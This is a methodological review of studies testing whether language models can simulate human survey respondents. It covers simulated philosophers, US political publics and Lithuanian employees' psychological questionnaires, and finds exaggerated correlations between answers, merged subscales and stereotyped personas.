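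Shi and Haupt say that specialists in ancient philosophy in the full survey were 26 percentage points more likely to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason (reasoning about what to do). The survey's tables list a correlation of 0.26 between this specialty and this view, so the 26 points may be that coefficient misread as a percentage. If a tenth of the respondents were specialists in ancient philosophy, a correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a difference of roughly 40 points. The models' average of 68.9 points would still exaggerate the difference, but by less than the paper suggests.

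The same example shows why the profile sample cannot identify spurious effects. The 1.9-point difference in that sample is not statistically significant, and Shi and Haupt include ancient philosophy in their table of candidate spurious effects, though their text classifies it as amplified. The full survey shows that the effect is real, but the 277 profiles contain too few relevant answers to detect it.

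The evidence that the biology effect is spurious is stronger than Shi and Haupt's own test suggests. They note that the survey reports no specialist effect for this pair, but the survey compared specialists on each question only in one or two related fields. For personal identity, that field was metaphysics, so philosophy of biology was not tested. A separate table of correlations between all specialities and all views lists values as low as 0.13 and does not include the biology pair, so any such correlation among human philosophers is probably very weak. In GPT-5.1, specialising in philosophy of biology accounts for 87% of the variance in answers about the biological view.

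Similar wording probably explains this. The name of the biological view resembles that of the speciality, but the view belongs to metaphysics, and studying evolution or genetics gives a philosopher no particular reason to hold it. The same seems to happen with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Its correlation with specialising in logic was 0.89 in GPT-5.1, 0.82 in Claude and 0.72 in GPT-4o. The 2020 survey lists no such correlation for logicians, and specialists in the philosophy of mathematics were somewhat less favourable to logicism than other philosophers (−0.19). In GPT-4o, specialists in metaphysics also tended to accept the metaphysical theory of vagueness (0.69).

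GPT-5.1's strongest correlation between a trait and a view is 0.93, about 1.9 times the maximum in the full survey, which is 0.48 between philosophy of religion and the design explanation. Shi and Haupt give the survey's maximum as 0.29, which would make the factor 3.2, but the survey's own tables include the higher value. All seven models exceed even the higher value. Some of their extreme correlations may depend on very few simulated philosophers, since a correlation can be close to 1 when only a handful accept a view and they share a rare speciality.

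The typical correlation between a trait and a view is weak in the models, as it is in the human sample, and clear exaggeration is confined to a small number of pairs. Across about 9,000 combinations of traits and views, the mean absolute correlation was 0.099 in the human sample and 0.077 to 0.091 in the models. Chance can account for the higher human mean, because each question had only about 53 human answers, and with so few, unrelated traits and views would give a mean of about 0.11. The models answered more often, so their chance levels are lower, between about 0.06 and 0.08, and all seven models slightly exceed them. After correction for the number of tests, about 70 to 150 of the 9,000 correlations were significant in each model.

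In the human sample, about 5% of the correlations were significant before correction, which is what chance alone would produce. Shi and Haupt give the same figure for the full survey, but this is hard to reconcile with its published results. The survey's tables contain well over 100 correlations between specialities and views with p-values below 0.0001, while chance would produce only about one such correlation in 9,000 tests. Human philosophers' views therefore do correlate with their specialities in many cases. The models get the strength of these correlations wrong, as well as some of the pairings between speciality and view.

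### From specialities to packages of views

Specialities can connect answers to different questions, as party labels do. In Claude's simulated answers, specialising in philosophy of religion correlated at 0.81 with the design explanation and at 0.71 with libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that determinism is false. If the speciality were the only connection between the two views, their correlation would be the product of these two correlations, 0.57.

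The human correlation between these two views is 0.50, so the simulated level would be almost right, but its source would be wrong. In the human data, the two views' correlations with the speciality are 0.48 and 0.28. Their product is only 0.13, so most of the human correlation must come from something else, probably religious belief, which many philosophers have without working on religion. A simulation that relies on the speciality label would reproduce the connection between the views among philosophers of religion but not among philosophers in other fields.

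This mechanism is plausible, but Shi and Haupt do not measure how much of the collapse it explains. That would require running the simulation again without the specialities in the prompts. In the March 2026 version of the abstract, they say that specialist effects partly drive the collapse. In the April version, they say only that the collapse is partly associated with these effects, which fits the evidence better.

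### Is the pattern wrong?

The pattern correlations in the main analysis are very low, at 0.04 to 0.16. Shi and Haupt's component analysis gives a slightly different range, 0.02 to 0.11, and they do not explain the difference. Claude has the highest correlation in both analyses. Qwen's correlation in the main analysis is not statistically significant (Mantel test, p = 0.086).

These scores have no human-to-human benchmark, but the number of answers gives a rough range for one. The earlier estimate that an error-free simulator would score about 0.3 assumed that the philosophers skipped questions at random. If instead 53 philosophers had answered every question and the rest had answered none, the standard error of a typical human correlation would be 0.14, and an error-free simulator would score about 0.6. The true limit is between these two values.

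Claude's score of 0.156 is therefore a quarter to a half of what an error-free simulator could achieve, and the other models reach less than a third. The match is still poor, but sparse human data and sampling error in the simulated correlations make it look worse than it is. Shi and Haupt recommend repeating the test with the survey's individual records, which would largely remove the error caused by sparse human data.

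Shi and Haupt's claim that the models compress disagreement into fewer dimensions is less secure. They base it on the finding that six components explain less of the variance in the human sample (22.4%) than in the models' answers. In the full 2020 survey, the first two components explained 21.1% and four more explained at least 2% each, so six components explained at least 29%. That is higher than the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and equal to Mistral's. The survey's analysts filled in missing answers statistically, which may have strengthened the components, while Shi and Haupt calculated each correlation from the people who had answered both questions. The difference between 22.4% and 29% could come from these methods or from the sample, but it is about as large as the difference that Shi and Haupt attribute to the models.

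The human components are also unstable. In one of Shi and Haupt's tables, the first human component depends most on true contradictions, philosophical progress, possible worlds, mind uploading and other minds. In another, only true contradictions and possible worlds remain in the top five. Neither version resembles the first component of the full survey, which combines rationalism and moral realism. The second to sixth components each explain only 2.5 to 3.3% of the variance. If 53 people answered 100 unrelated questions, chance would produce a first component that explained about 5.5%. A model could therefore reproduce the real structure of philosophers' disagreements and still fail to match these components.

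Shi and Haupt also argue that models group questions by surface topic, while human disagreement crosses topics. The first components of GPT-4o and Claude depend mainly on questions about consciousness and the mind, and in Claude's case also on God. But four of Claude's five highest loadings are for rival answers to two questions. Functionalism and dualism answer the question about consciousness, and the cosmological and ontological arguments answer the question about which argument for God is strongest. A philosopher who accepts one answer usually rejects its rival, so the format of the questions produces some of this grouping.

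Human views also often correlate within a topic. The strongest correlations in the 2020 survey include the one between theism and design, and those within two pairs of views about the nature of time. A fairer test would be whether models reproduce specific correlations across topics, such as the one between theism and views on abortion.

The remaining evidence for over-correlation compares histograms of the correlations. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human histograms ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, which shows that they differ but not which has the stronger correlations. Sampling error also widens the human histogram. Over-correlation between philosophical questions is plausible because some labels strongly determine several answers, but these data do not establish it for the whole questionnaire.

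### A panel of simulated experts

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, and a developer might want to consult moral philosophers about what those values require. Simulated philosophers would be cheaper and always available. Shi and Haupt object that real philosophers have no consensus for developers to adopt, but a simulated panel may suggest that they do.

The survey supports the first point, with exceptions. Three quarters of respondents considered capital punishment impermissible. But 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person but save five, 63% would divert it, 13% would not, and the rest gave other answers.

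A simulated panel could turn such a majority into unanimity if each member gave the most common answer for their profile. The result on the trolley problem would then leave out the views of more than a third of the profession. The developer's choice of specialities would also affect the outcome too much. Adding two philosophers of religion to a human panel makes it likely to include at least one theist, but the existing members may already include some. In a panel simulated by GPT-5.1, the two new members might well be the only theists.

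Shi and Haupt found the largest prediction errors in philosophy of religion, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 in philosophy of science. Applied ethics was also above average, at 0.27. They conclude that the distortion is most severe in areas that matter for values. The errors differ between areas partly because philosophers disagree more about some questions than others. On arguments for theism, the human standard deviation was about 0.41 and the models' average error was 0.45. On other minds, where almost all philosophers gave the same answer, the standard deviation was 0.04 and the average error was 0.11. Predicting the average human answer for every philosopher would have been more accurate on both questions. Errors in philosophy of religion also varied widely between models, from 0.19 for Claude to 0.69 for Llama, so a model can do well in this area.

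To check whether a simulated panel is realistic, developers would need to compare it with survey answers from the people it is supposed to represent. Asking a few real philosophers whether it looks realistic would be a poor safeguard. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to estimate how views were distributed in their own profession, the estimates were quite inaccurate.

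## Simulated US publics

Tests on the American public give firmer evidence about correlations than tests on philosophers do, because hundreds or thousands of people answer the same questions in academic surveys. Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint in 28 models than in the 2024 General Social Survey (GSS) across 52 attitude questions. They estimated the uncertainty in the human results by resampling the GSS respondents and using multiple imputation, which fills each missing answer several times with different plausible values.

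### What connects a simulated person's answers

Barrie and Cerina then recalculated constraint with the persona traits held constant, so that it measured only how answers were related among people with the same traits. Constraint fell in both groups, but far more among the simulated respondents. They conclude that demographic traits account for more of the belief structure in models than in people.

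For two opinions x and y and one trait z, the correlation with the trait held constant is the partial correlation:

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.20 among real people, and each has a correlation of 0.25 with party. Holding party constant lowers the correlation between the opinions to 0.15, so party accounts for about a quarter of it. Now suppose that in a simulation the opinions have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.65 with party. Holding party constant then lowers the correlation between the opinions to 0.13, so party accounts for almost three quarters of it. Within a party, the two opinions would be slightly less correlated among simulated respondents than among real ones.

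Part of such a result can come from asking each question in a new conversation, where only the profile connects a simulated person's answers. Holding the whole profile constant should then remove nearly all the correlation, however good the simulation is. But asking questions separately does not explain why the profile produces more correlation than real people show.

*Answering the persona, not the person* used the European Social Survey to measure the effect of the profile. Its 14,000 simulated respondents each had the profile of one real participant, including country and personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions. The profile explained 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers. In the simulations, it explained variation equal to 62% of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The unexplained variation was about 81% of the human variance for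 the real participants, 27% for Gemini and 17% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total variance was still about 89% of the human variance, so a profile can explain most of the variation in simulated answers even with little variance collapse.

The study also calculated that people's answers had the equivalent of 9.7 independent dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini's and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's. If this calculation used correlation matrices, these values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the simulations.

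The models depended on more than one label in the profile. Values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation among people, but more than half in Gemini and about 70% in GPT-5-mini. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute for a question, the second most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed only about half of the variation that the profile explained. Without a party label, an American persona might therefore still get a package of opinions from its ideology or religion.

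### Variation that the main dimension leaves out

A simulation can have a strong first component that differs from the human one. To rule this out, Barrie and Cerina projected the simulated answers onto the components of the GSS, measuring how much the simulated respondents differ along each human dimension. They found that the models overemphasised the leading dimension and lacked secondary structure.

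The example of the town with four spending and transport proposals shows what this adds to the first component's share. The residents' leading component is general support for all four. The second separates residents who prefer the library and museum from those who prefer the bypass and cheaper parking. The table gives the variance along these components for the residents and for three simulators. One simulator doubles every correlation, another assigns the high correlations to the wrong pairs, and the third gives every pair a correlation of 0.4.

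| Component among residents | People | Doubled | Rearranged | Every pair at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for all four proposals | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Culture against roads and parking | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The other two together | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The rearranged simulator has the same first-component share as the residents, but in the projection its variance along the division between culture and transport is about a third lower. Barrie and Cerina's description best fits the last column, where the simulated residents differ mainly in how much they support everything.

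In American surveys, the leading dimension usually runs from liberal to conservative. If a simulated public varies too much along it and too little in other ways, a campaign that polls that public will find too few people who, for example, want both higher taxes on the rich and tougher sentencing. Some loss of variation on the secondary dimensions is normal, because components fit the sample they come from slightly better than any other sample. A second human sample would show how much loss to expect.

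### Three surveys and three model families

Bang and colleagues broke the distortion down by issue and party. Their first survey uses the control group from an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces. These 622 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. In the second, 856 GSS respondents from 2024 answered 12 questions on subjects from abortion to confidence in institutions. In the third, 1,284 people gave their views on federal spending in five areas.

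The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and, for the first survey only, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each received a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party identification and ideology. The table gives each statistic as a multiple of the human value. Its first row compares two separate human samples, which shows how far the ratio can differ from 1 by chance.

| Model and survey | Correlation across issues | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation within parties | Variance explained by party |
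|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human samples | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Qwen, opinion pieces | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, GSS | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, opinion pieces | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, GSS | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, opinion pieces | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

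Every simulated value lies well outside the range for two human samples. On the two surveys with several questions per issue, correlations between questions on the same issue are also too strong, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Those correlations are already high among people, which leaves less room for exaggeration.

The correlations here are Pearson's, while Barrie and Cerina used polychoric ones. The excess appears with both, so the choice of coefficient is unlikely to have produced it.

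Even large ratios would matter little in practice if the human correlations were very small, but the size of those correlations can be estimated. For comparison, Bang and colleagues used a program that drew every answer independently from the overall answer shares. Its correlations, which came from chance alone, were 0.37 times the human average on the opinion-piece survey, 0.40 times on the GSS and 0.16 times on the spending survey. The comparisons used 155, 214 and 321 people respectively. With samples of those sizes, chance produces average correlations of about 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, so the human averages must have been roughly 0.17, 0.14 and 0.28. On the opinion-piece survey, the average correlation between unrelated issues would then be about 0.3 for Qwen, 0.5 for Gemma and 0.8 for GPT-6.1-Sol. At 0.8, a simulated person's view on climate policy would largely predict their view on veterans'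 care.

Old human data cannot explain the excess, because both open models showed their largest excess on the GSS, whose answers date from 2024. Survey dates could have mattered because American opinion has become more constrained since the 1980s, as Hare found, and the persona text gave no date. The models might therefore have been simulating today's public while the human answers came from an earlier one.

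### How much of the excess comes from party?

Party explained 7.56 times as much of the variance in answers among GPT-6.1-Sol's simulated respondents as among the human respondents. Because it can't explain more than 100% of the variance, it explained at most 13% among the humans. The party gaps and the spread within parties imply that the human figure was about 10%. Party would then explain about three quarters of the variance among the simulated respondents, so those in the same party would disagree little.

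Party accounts for only part of the correlation between issues among people. When the program instead drew answers from the shares within each party, so that only party connected a simulated person's opinions, correlations across issues were 0.49, 0.66 and 0.45 times the human averages on the three surveys. These ratios are above the chance levels of 0.37, 0.40 and 0.16 but far below 1. Most of the remaining correlation must come from connections between opinions among members of the same party.

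Models also exaggerate the correlations across issues. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the human answer shares within each party, the gap between the parties matched the human gap almost exactly, but correlations across issues were still too strong, at 1.13 to 1.33 times the human level for Qwen and 1.45 to 2.03 times for Gemma. The ideology label in the profile is a likely cause. A model can place every moderate Republican to the left of every conservative Republican on all five issues, whereas real moderates are often moderate on only some issues.

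### Why GPT-6.1-Sol's result is hard to interpret

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four statistics, but it was the only model that answered all of a persona's questions in one call. The open models answered each question separately, and Bang and colleagues drew those answers from the probabilities of the options. In a single call, a model can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, which adds correlation that asking the questions separately cannot produce.

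The size of this effect is unknown. Lam and colleagues' comparison of the two procedures does not measure it, because in both the model's context included some of its other answers. Running Qwen in a single call, or GPT-6.1-Sol one question at a time, would separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure. Until someone does this, the factor of 4.65 describes only GPT-6.1-Sol run in a single call.

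### Consistency when questions are repeated

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) use eleven tests to compare nine models with 20 sources of human data. They conclude that models often answer "too consistently". They use the phrase mainly for answers to repeated and reworded questions, but Bang and colleagues cite the conclusion in a passage about correlations between different questions.

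One source is a personality questionnaire that repeats some items. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases. The models ranged from 54% for Qwen to 99% for Gemma, and seven of the nine were more consistent than people. In another test, respondents rated how likely they would be to believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. About 48% of people lowered their rating at least once as agreement rose, but no simulated respondent did. The models saw all five levels in one request, which makes it easy to produce ratings that never fall.

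Eight models also gave the same answer to both questions in every pair that differed only in wording, while people did so about 85% of the time. The models had no persona in this test, so the result is weak evidence about simulated publics.

A model can give repeatable answers that contradict each other. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, but when given two opposite statements, it accepted both or rejected both about 21% of the time. Qwen did so 24% of the time, and people 8%.

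Excess repeatability can nevertheless contribute to over-correlation, because random variation in people's answers weakens the correlations between them. If every answer has a test-retest correlation of ρ, the observed correlations are about ρ times what they would be without that variation. In the opinion-piece survey, the human test-retest correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly people identified with a party. Perfectly repeatable answers would strengthen correlations by a factor of about 1.5, which is too small to explain Gemma's 2.80 or GPT-6.1-Sol's 4.65. Excess repeatability cannot explain Qwen's over-correlation at all, because Qwen's simulated respondents were less repeatable than people.

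The benchmark includes the US Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey for March 2026, which covered life satisfaction, mental health and trust in institutions. In people's answers, correlations between questions on the same subject were about 0.20 higher than between questions on different subjects. In answers from DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Qwen, the difference was between −0.09 and 0.07, so answers on life satisfaction were correlated with answers on trust in institutions about as strongly as with other answers on life satisfaction.

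This shows that the pattern of correlations was wrong, but not that their level was too high, because the difference would also shrink if correlations within a subject were too weak. The other five models have no usable estimate, three of them because they gave every simulated person the same answer to at least one question.

Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, funded the benchmark. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* declares that its authors are founders or employees of the company. The benchmark tested general-purpose models, however, and they did not perform well.

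### A population of ideologues?

Bang and colleagues compare the simulated public to a population of ideologues, using Converse's term for the few people who organise their opinions around a general idea of politics. Barrie and Cerina's finding of a dominant leading dimension supports the comparison, as does the strength of the correlations. Issue opinions were about 2.3 times as closely related among Converse's congressional candidates as among the public. Qwen's and Gemma's factors fall on either side of 2.3, and GPT-6.1-Sol's is twice as high.

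Simulated respondents resemble Converse's ideologues less in the source of their constraint. Ideologues derive their positions from principles that differ between people of the same age, race and education, so their opinions should remain closely related when demographic traits are held constant. Among simulated respondents, most of the excess constraint seems to depend on those traits, though this may be partly because the questions were asked separately.

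Ideologues should also hold stable opinions. Qwen's simulated respondents were too consistent across issues, but after adjustment to the human answer shares, their test-retest reliability was only 0.62 to 0.67 times that of people on the three surveys. Gemma's ratios were 1.09 to 1.19, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 1.38 without the adjustment, so the respondents simulated by those two models were more like ideologues.

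Framing experiments, which test whether how an issue is presented changes opinions about it, provide further evidence against the comparison. A single news item should do little to change the views of someone with firm principles. In the third survey, which was part of a framing experiment, people read news items about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before giving their views on spending. Reading a relevant item moved people's answers by 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's simulated respondents and 0.45 for Gemma's.

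Simulated respondents therefore resemble stereotypes more than ideologues. They give the answer the model associates with their labels, and readily change it when the prompt contains something new. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing 526 personas with participants in America in One Room, an event at which US voters discussed policy. After reading balanced information, people became less hostile towards the other party, while the personas simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. The study attributes this to the personas conforming to the model's stereotypes of them.

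The standard profile also gives a model no way to reproduce a main feature of Converse's account, that constraint increases with political involvement. The profile includes a person's party and ideology but not whether they follow politics. A Republican activist and a Republican who rarely reads the news can therefore have the same profile, even though the activist's opinions would usually be more closely connected.

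### Larger, newer and instruction-tuned models

No study has yet shown whether constraint rises or falls with a model's size, release date or training. Showing this would require comparing models that differ in only one of these respects and are asked the same questions in the same way.

Bang and colleagues write that the problem "does not ease with scale", but their three models came from different developers. GPT-6.1-Sol answered in a different format from the other two. Qwen and Gemma have similar total sizes, though Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. The comparison shows that a more capable model can still have the problem, but it doesn't show how constraint changes with size.

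The difference between Qwen and Gemma depends on how random their answers are. Bang and colleagues tested sharpened personas, which nearly always gave their most likely answer. With answer shares matched to the human totals, sharpening raised Qwen's correlations across issues on the spending survey from 1.41 to 2.10 times the human level. Gemma's barely changed, from 1.74 to 1.73, because its answers were already nearly fixed. Sharpening therefore made Qwen's correlations stronger than Gemma's on this survey, but Gemma's remained stronger on the other two.

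For newer models, the best evidence concerns psychological questionnaires. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had the models complete another. They compared the resulting correlations between questionnaires with those in a panel of 2,058 people. The newest of three Llama releases, all with 70 billion parameters, did worst on two of the three main measures. A newer release can therefore be less accurate, but lower accuracy could mean correlations that are too weak, too strong or between the wrong questionnaires. All three releases are now old.

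Instruction tuning is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. It could increase constraint by making the model follow the persona more closely. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measured how answers to 47 questions changed when the persona's traits changed. In six pairs of models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the changes in the base model predicted 62 to 81% of the variance in the changes in its instruction-tuned version. Much of the association between traits and answers therefore seems to exist before tuning. But this statistic doesn't show whether tuning strengthens the association, because the base model would still predict the changes perfectly if tuning doubled the effect of every trait. The study also does not attribute the changes to either stage of training.

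Some evidence suggests that tuning affects disagreement on single questions. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed. This fits the idea that tuning contributes to variance collapse, but the comparison covers answer shares, not correlations.

GPT-3's associations were slightly too weak in Argyle and colleagues' test, whereas the 2026 models' answers were over-correlated. This difference alone does not show that constraint has increased, because GPT-3 had eleven of each person's real answers in its prompt and the newer models had only a short profile. A fairer test would give GPT-3's successors the same eleven answers, or give an old base model the short profile.

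## Psychological questionnaires whose separate traits merge

Psychologists choose the statements (items) in a questionnaire to go together, unlike the issues in a political survey. They decide which traits to measure, write several items for each, and test them on people. They keep the items whose answers correlate strongly with answers on the same trait and less strongly with answers on other traits. Researchers therefore know which correlations should be high before they simulate anyone, and party labels cannot produce them.

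The items that measure one trait form a subscale, and a person's score on it is usually the average of their answers. Subscales have discriminant validity if they measure traits that differ from one another. A common check is the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT):

HTMT = r̄_AB / √(r̄_AA · r̄_BB)

Here r̄_AB is the mean correlation between items on subscale A and items on subscale B, and r̄_AA and r̄_BB are the mean correlations within each subscale. By convention, a ratio below 0.85 is adequate. If the mean correlation is 0.5 within both subscales and 0.4 between them, the ratio is 0.80. Adding 0.2 to every correlation raises the ratio to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, so the subscales fail the check. Multiplying every correlation by 1.4 instead leaves the ratio at 0.80.

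### Four questionnaires and 37 models

For their August 2026 audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used data that Šarkauskaitė had collected for a master's thesis in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown. The data came from a convenience sample of 263 employees, reached through professional and personal networks. About three quarters were women and a third were managers.

| Questionnaire | Items | Subscales |
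|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 18 | Task performance, contextual performance (contributions beyond one's own tasks), counterproductive behaviour |
| Attitudes to change | 18 | Cognitive, affective, behavioural |
| Work engagement | 17 | Vigour, dedication, absorption |
| Engagement with change | 15 | Three, written for the thesis |

Each of the 37 models answered in Lithuanian as 100 of these employees, using the full profiles described earlier. It answered all 68 items in one call. The prompt did not show which items belonged together.

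Of the 12 pairs of subscales in the four questionnaires, 4 had an HTMT above 0.85 among the employees, so even the real answers do not separate every trait. Among the simulated respondents, an average of 67% of the pairs with a calculable HTMT exceeded 0.85. Mistral Large 3 exceeded it on 11 of 12 pairs, while Qwen 3.5 matched the human rate. Cronbach's alpha was higher for the simulated respondents than for the employees in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale.

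The models kept some of the structure. In all of them, items correlated most strongly within a subscale, less strongly across subscales of the same questionnaire, and least across questionnaires. Factor similarity (Tucker's φ) exceeded chance for work performance in all 30 models with a usable solution, but for attitudes to change in only 16 of 37.

This difference may help explain a more favourable result. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports four preregistered studies with nationally representative samples, in which simulated data reliably reproduced human factor structures but not individuals' answers. Simulated data can reproduce the factor structure of very different traits and still merge traits that are more alike.

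Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two reasons for the merging, but did not test them. A model may turn the profile into a general impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to both task and contextual performance. It may also give a rating early and repeat it for statements with similar wording.

Their analysis of one statement, "I don't like changes", fits the first explanation. The profile included the person's rating of how relevant recent changes at work were to them. This rating correlated only weakly with disliking change among the employees (−0.14), but strongly on average across 31 models (−0.72). One 29-year-old woman rated the changes 9 out of 10 for relevance but disliked change more than anyone else on the 30-person test panel, answering 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other. If a model bases its answers to every statement about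 change on this one rating, the beliefs, feelings and behaviour it simulates for a person can hardly differ from one another.

The models did not generally exaggerate differences between groups, although models do exaggerate differences between political parties. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the observed difference of 0.46. But on a typical item, the simulated answers varied only about half as much as the human ones, so a group difference of the same size can explain a larger share of their variation.

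### A rival that uses no language model

The pattern correlation between simulated and human answers was 0.81 for the best model, MiniMax M2.7, and 0.74 for the median model. The Gaussian copula that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used for comparison reached 0.95. It generates answers in four steps:

1. Record the human answer shares for each item and divide a bell curve into sections of the same sizes. If 10% of people answered 1, the lowest tenth of the curve stands for 1.
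2. Convert the human answers to positions on these curves and calculate the correlation between every pair of items.
3. For each new respondent, draw 68 random positions that follow those correlations.
4. Convert each position back into an answer, using the sections from the first step.

Suppose the answer shares on two items are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, which puts the boundaries at −1.28, −0.52, 0.52 and 1.28. If the first draw is 0.9, the first answer is 4. If the correlation is 0.5, half of that draw carries over, so the second position is 0.5 × 0.9 plus √0.75 times an independent random number. With a random number of −0.3, the second position is 0.19 and the second answer is 3.

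The score of 0.95 overstates the copula's advantage. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted the copula to the same 263 people whose answers served as the standard, and they generated 263 respondents with it but only 100 with each language model. In their October follow-up, they generated 100 respondents with the copula and also fitted one to only the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not received. Because the standard still included those 163, the researchers also compared each source with the other 100 employees alone.

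| Source | Pattern correlation with all 263 | Pattern correlation with the 100 profiled employees |
|---|---|---|
| Copula fitted to all 263 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.81 | 0.67 (average of 20 samples) |
| A second sample of 100 employees | – | 0.73 (average of 20 samples) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In the last column, the median model comes close to a second sample of real people. The copula fitted to other people's answers reached 0.77 with 2,000 generated respondents instead of 100, and the best language models reached 0.78, so these results do not show that the copula reproduces the pattern better than the best models.

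The copula is a fair comparison when a researcher already has answers from similar people and wants to know whether a language model adds anything. It cannot be used for a new questionnaire until people have answered the same items. It is still unknown how many people would have to answer before a copula became the better choice.

Lacking profile information does not put the copula at a disadvantage, since its pattern correlation did not improve when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė added the profile fields the models receive. A regression that predicted each answer from the profile alone reached only 0.23 in the follow-up. Most of the human pattern therefore comes from differences between people that the profile leaves out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė argue that a model can reproduce the pattern only by inventing such differences.

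Classifiers trained to distinguish real respondents from simulated ones separated every language model's answers from human answers almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on answers from the copula fitted to all 263 people.

An error in the first version of the August audit shows how much these scores depend on how answers are coded. Thirteen items are worded in the opposite direction, such as "I usually resist new ideas". Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reversed the human answers to these items but not the models'. Correcting this raised every model's pattern correlation, by a median of 0.37, and moved gpt-5.4-mini from first to tenth place in the overall ranking.

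### Why averaging the models made the sample worse

Averaging several people's guesses about a quantity often improves the estimate because their errors partly cancel. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė similarly averaged the 37 models' answers to each item for each persona. The resulting sample had an overall similarity score of 0.560, below the 0.586 of the worst single model.

Its pattern correlation was 0.752, slightly better than the median model's. Its total was low because it scored lower than all but one of the models on answer distributions, and zero on the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement.

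Averaging the models' answers keeps what they have in common and cancels what differs. Suppose each model's answers have a shared variance of 0.2, the same in every model, and a unique variance of 0.8, independent across models. Averaging 37 models reduces the unique variance to 0.8/37, or about 0.02. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47, and the correlation between items rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The effect is smaller in real models because they make similar errors, but averaging still removes differences between respondents that a survey is meant to measure.

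Inflated correlations would also explain the score of zero. The indirect effect was 0.16 among the employees, and a sample scores zero if its effect differs from that by at least 0.5. Five single models also scored zero, all because their effects were too large, between 0.69 and 1.19.

### Decision models

In September and October 2026, several companies released what they call decision models. These take a profile and a list of questions and, instead of text, return a probability for each point on the answer scale. One of them, Jev 1.13, received the profile of a 22-year-old employee and the item "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time". It assigned probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% to the five options. The average is 3.15, which rounds to an answer of 3.

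In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared 14 decision models with 47 text-generating models, 11 of them newer than those in the August audit. The table shows how strong the correlations were, how well the subscales were separated, and how closely the pattern matched that of all 263 employees. The fourth column is the mean correlation within subscales minus the mean correlation between subscales of the same questionnaire.

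| Source | Mean correlation between items | Variance on first component | Within minus between subscales | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 employees | 0.22 | 28% | 0.16 | – |
| The 100 profiled employees | 0.25 | 33% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 0.36 | 49% | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (text) | 0.23 | 29% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna (text) | 0.24 | 32% | 0.16 | 0.57 |
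| GPT-6 Luna (decision) | 0.23 | 29% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Jev 1.13 (decision) | 0.41 | 47% | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Tev1 4B (decision) | 0.32 | 42% | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The 100 profiled employees are the fairest comparison, because each simulated sample uses the same profiles and is about the same size. Of the 47 text-generating models, 42 had a higher mean correlation than these employees. The newer models reproduced the pattern no better than the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most over-correlated model in Bang and colleagues' political surveys, had the lowest pattern correlation of the 47, at 0.45.

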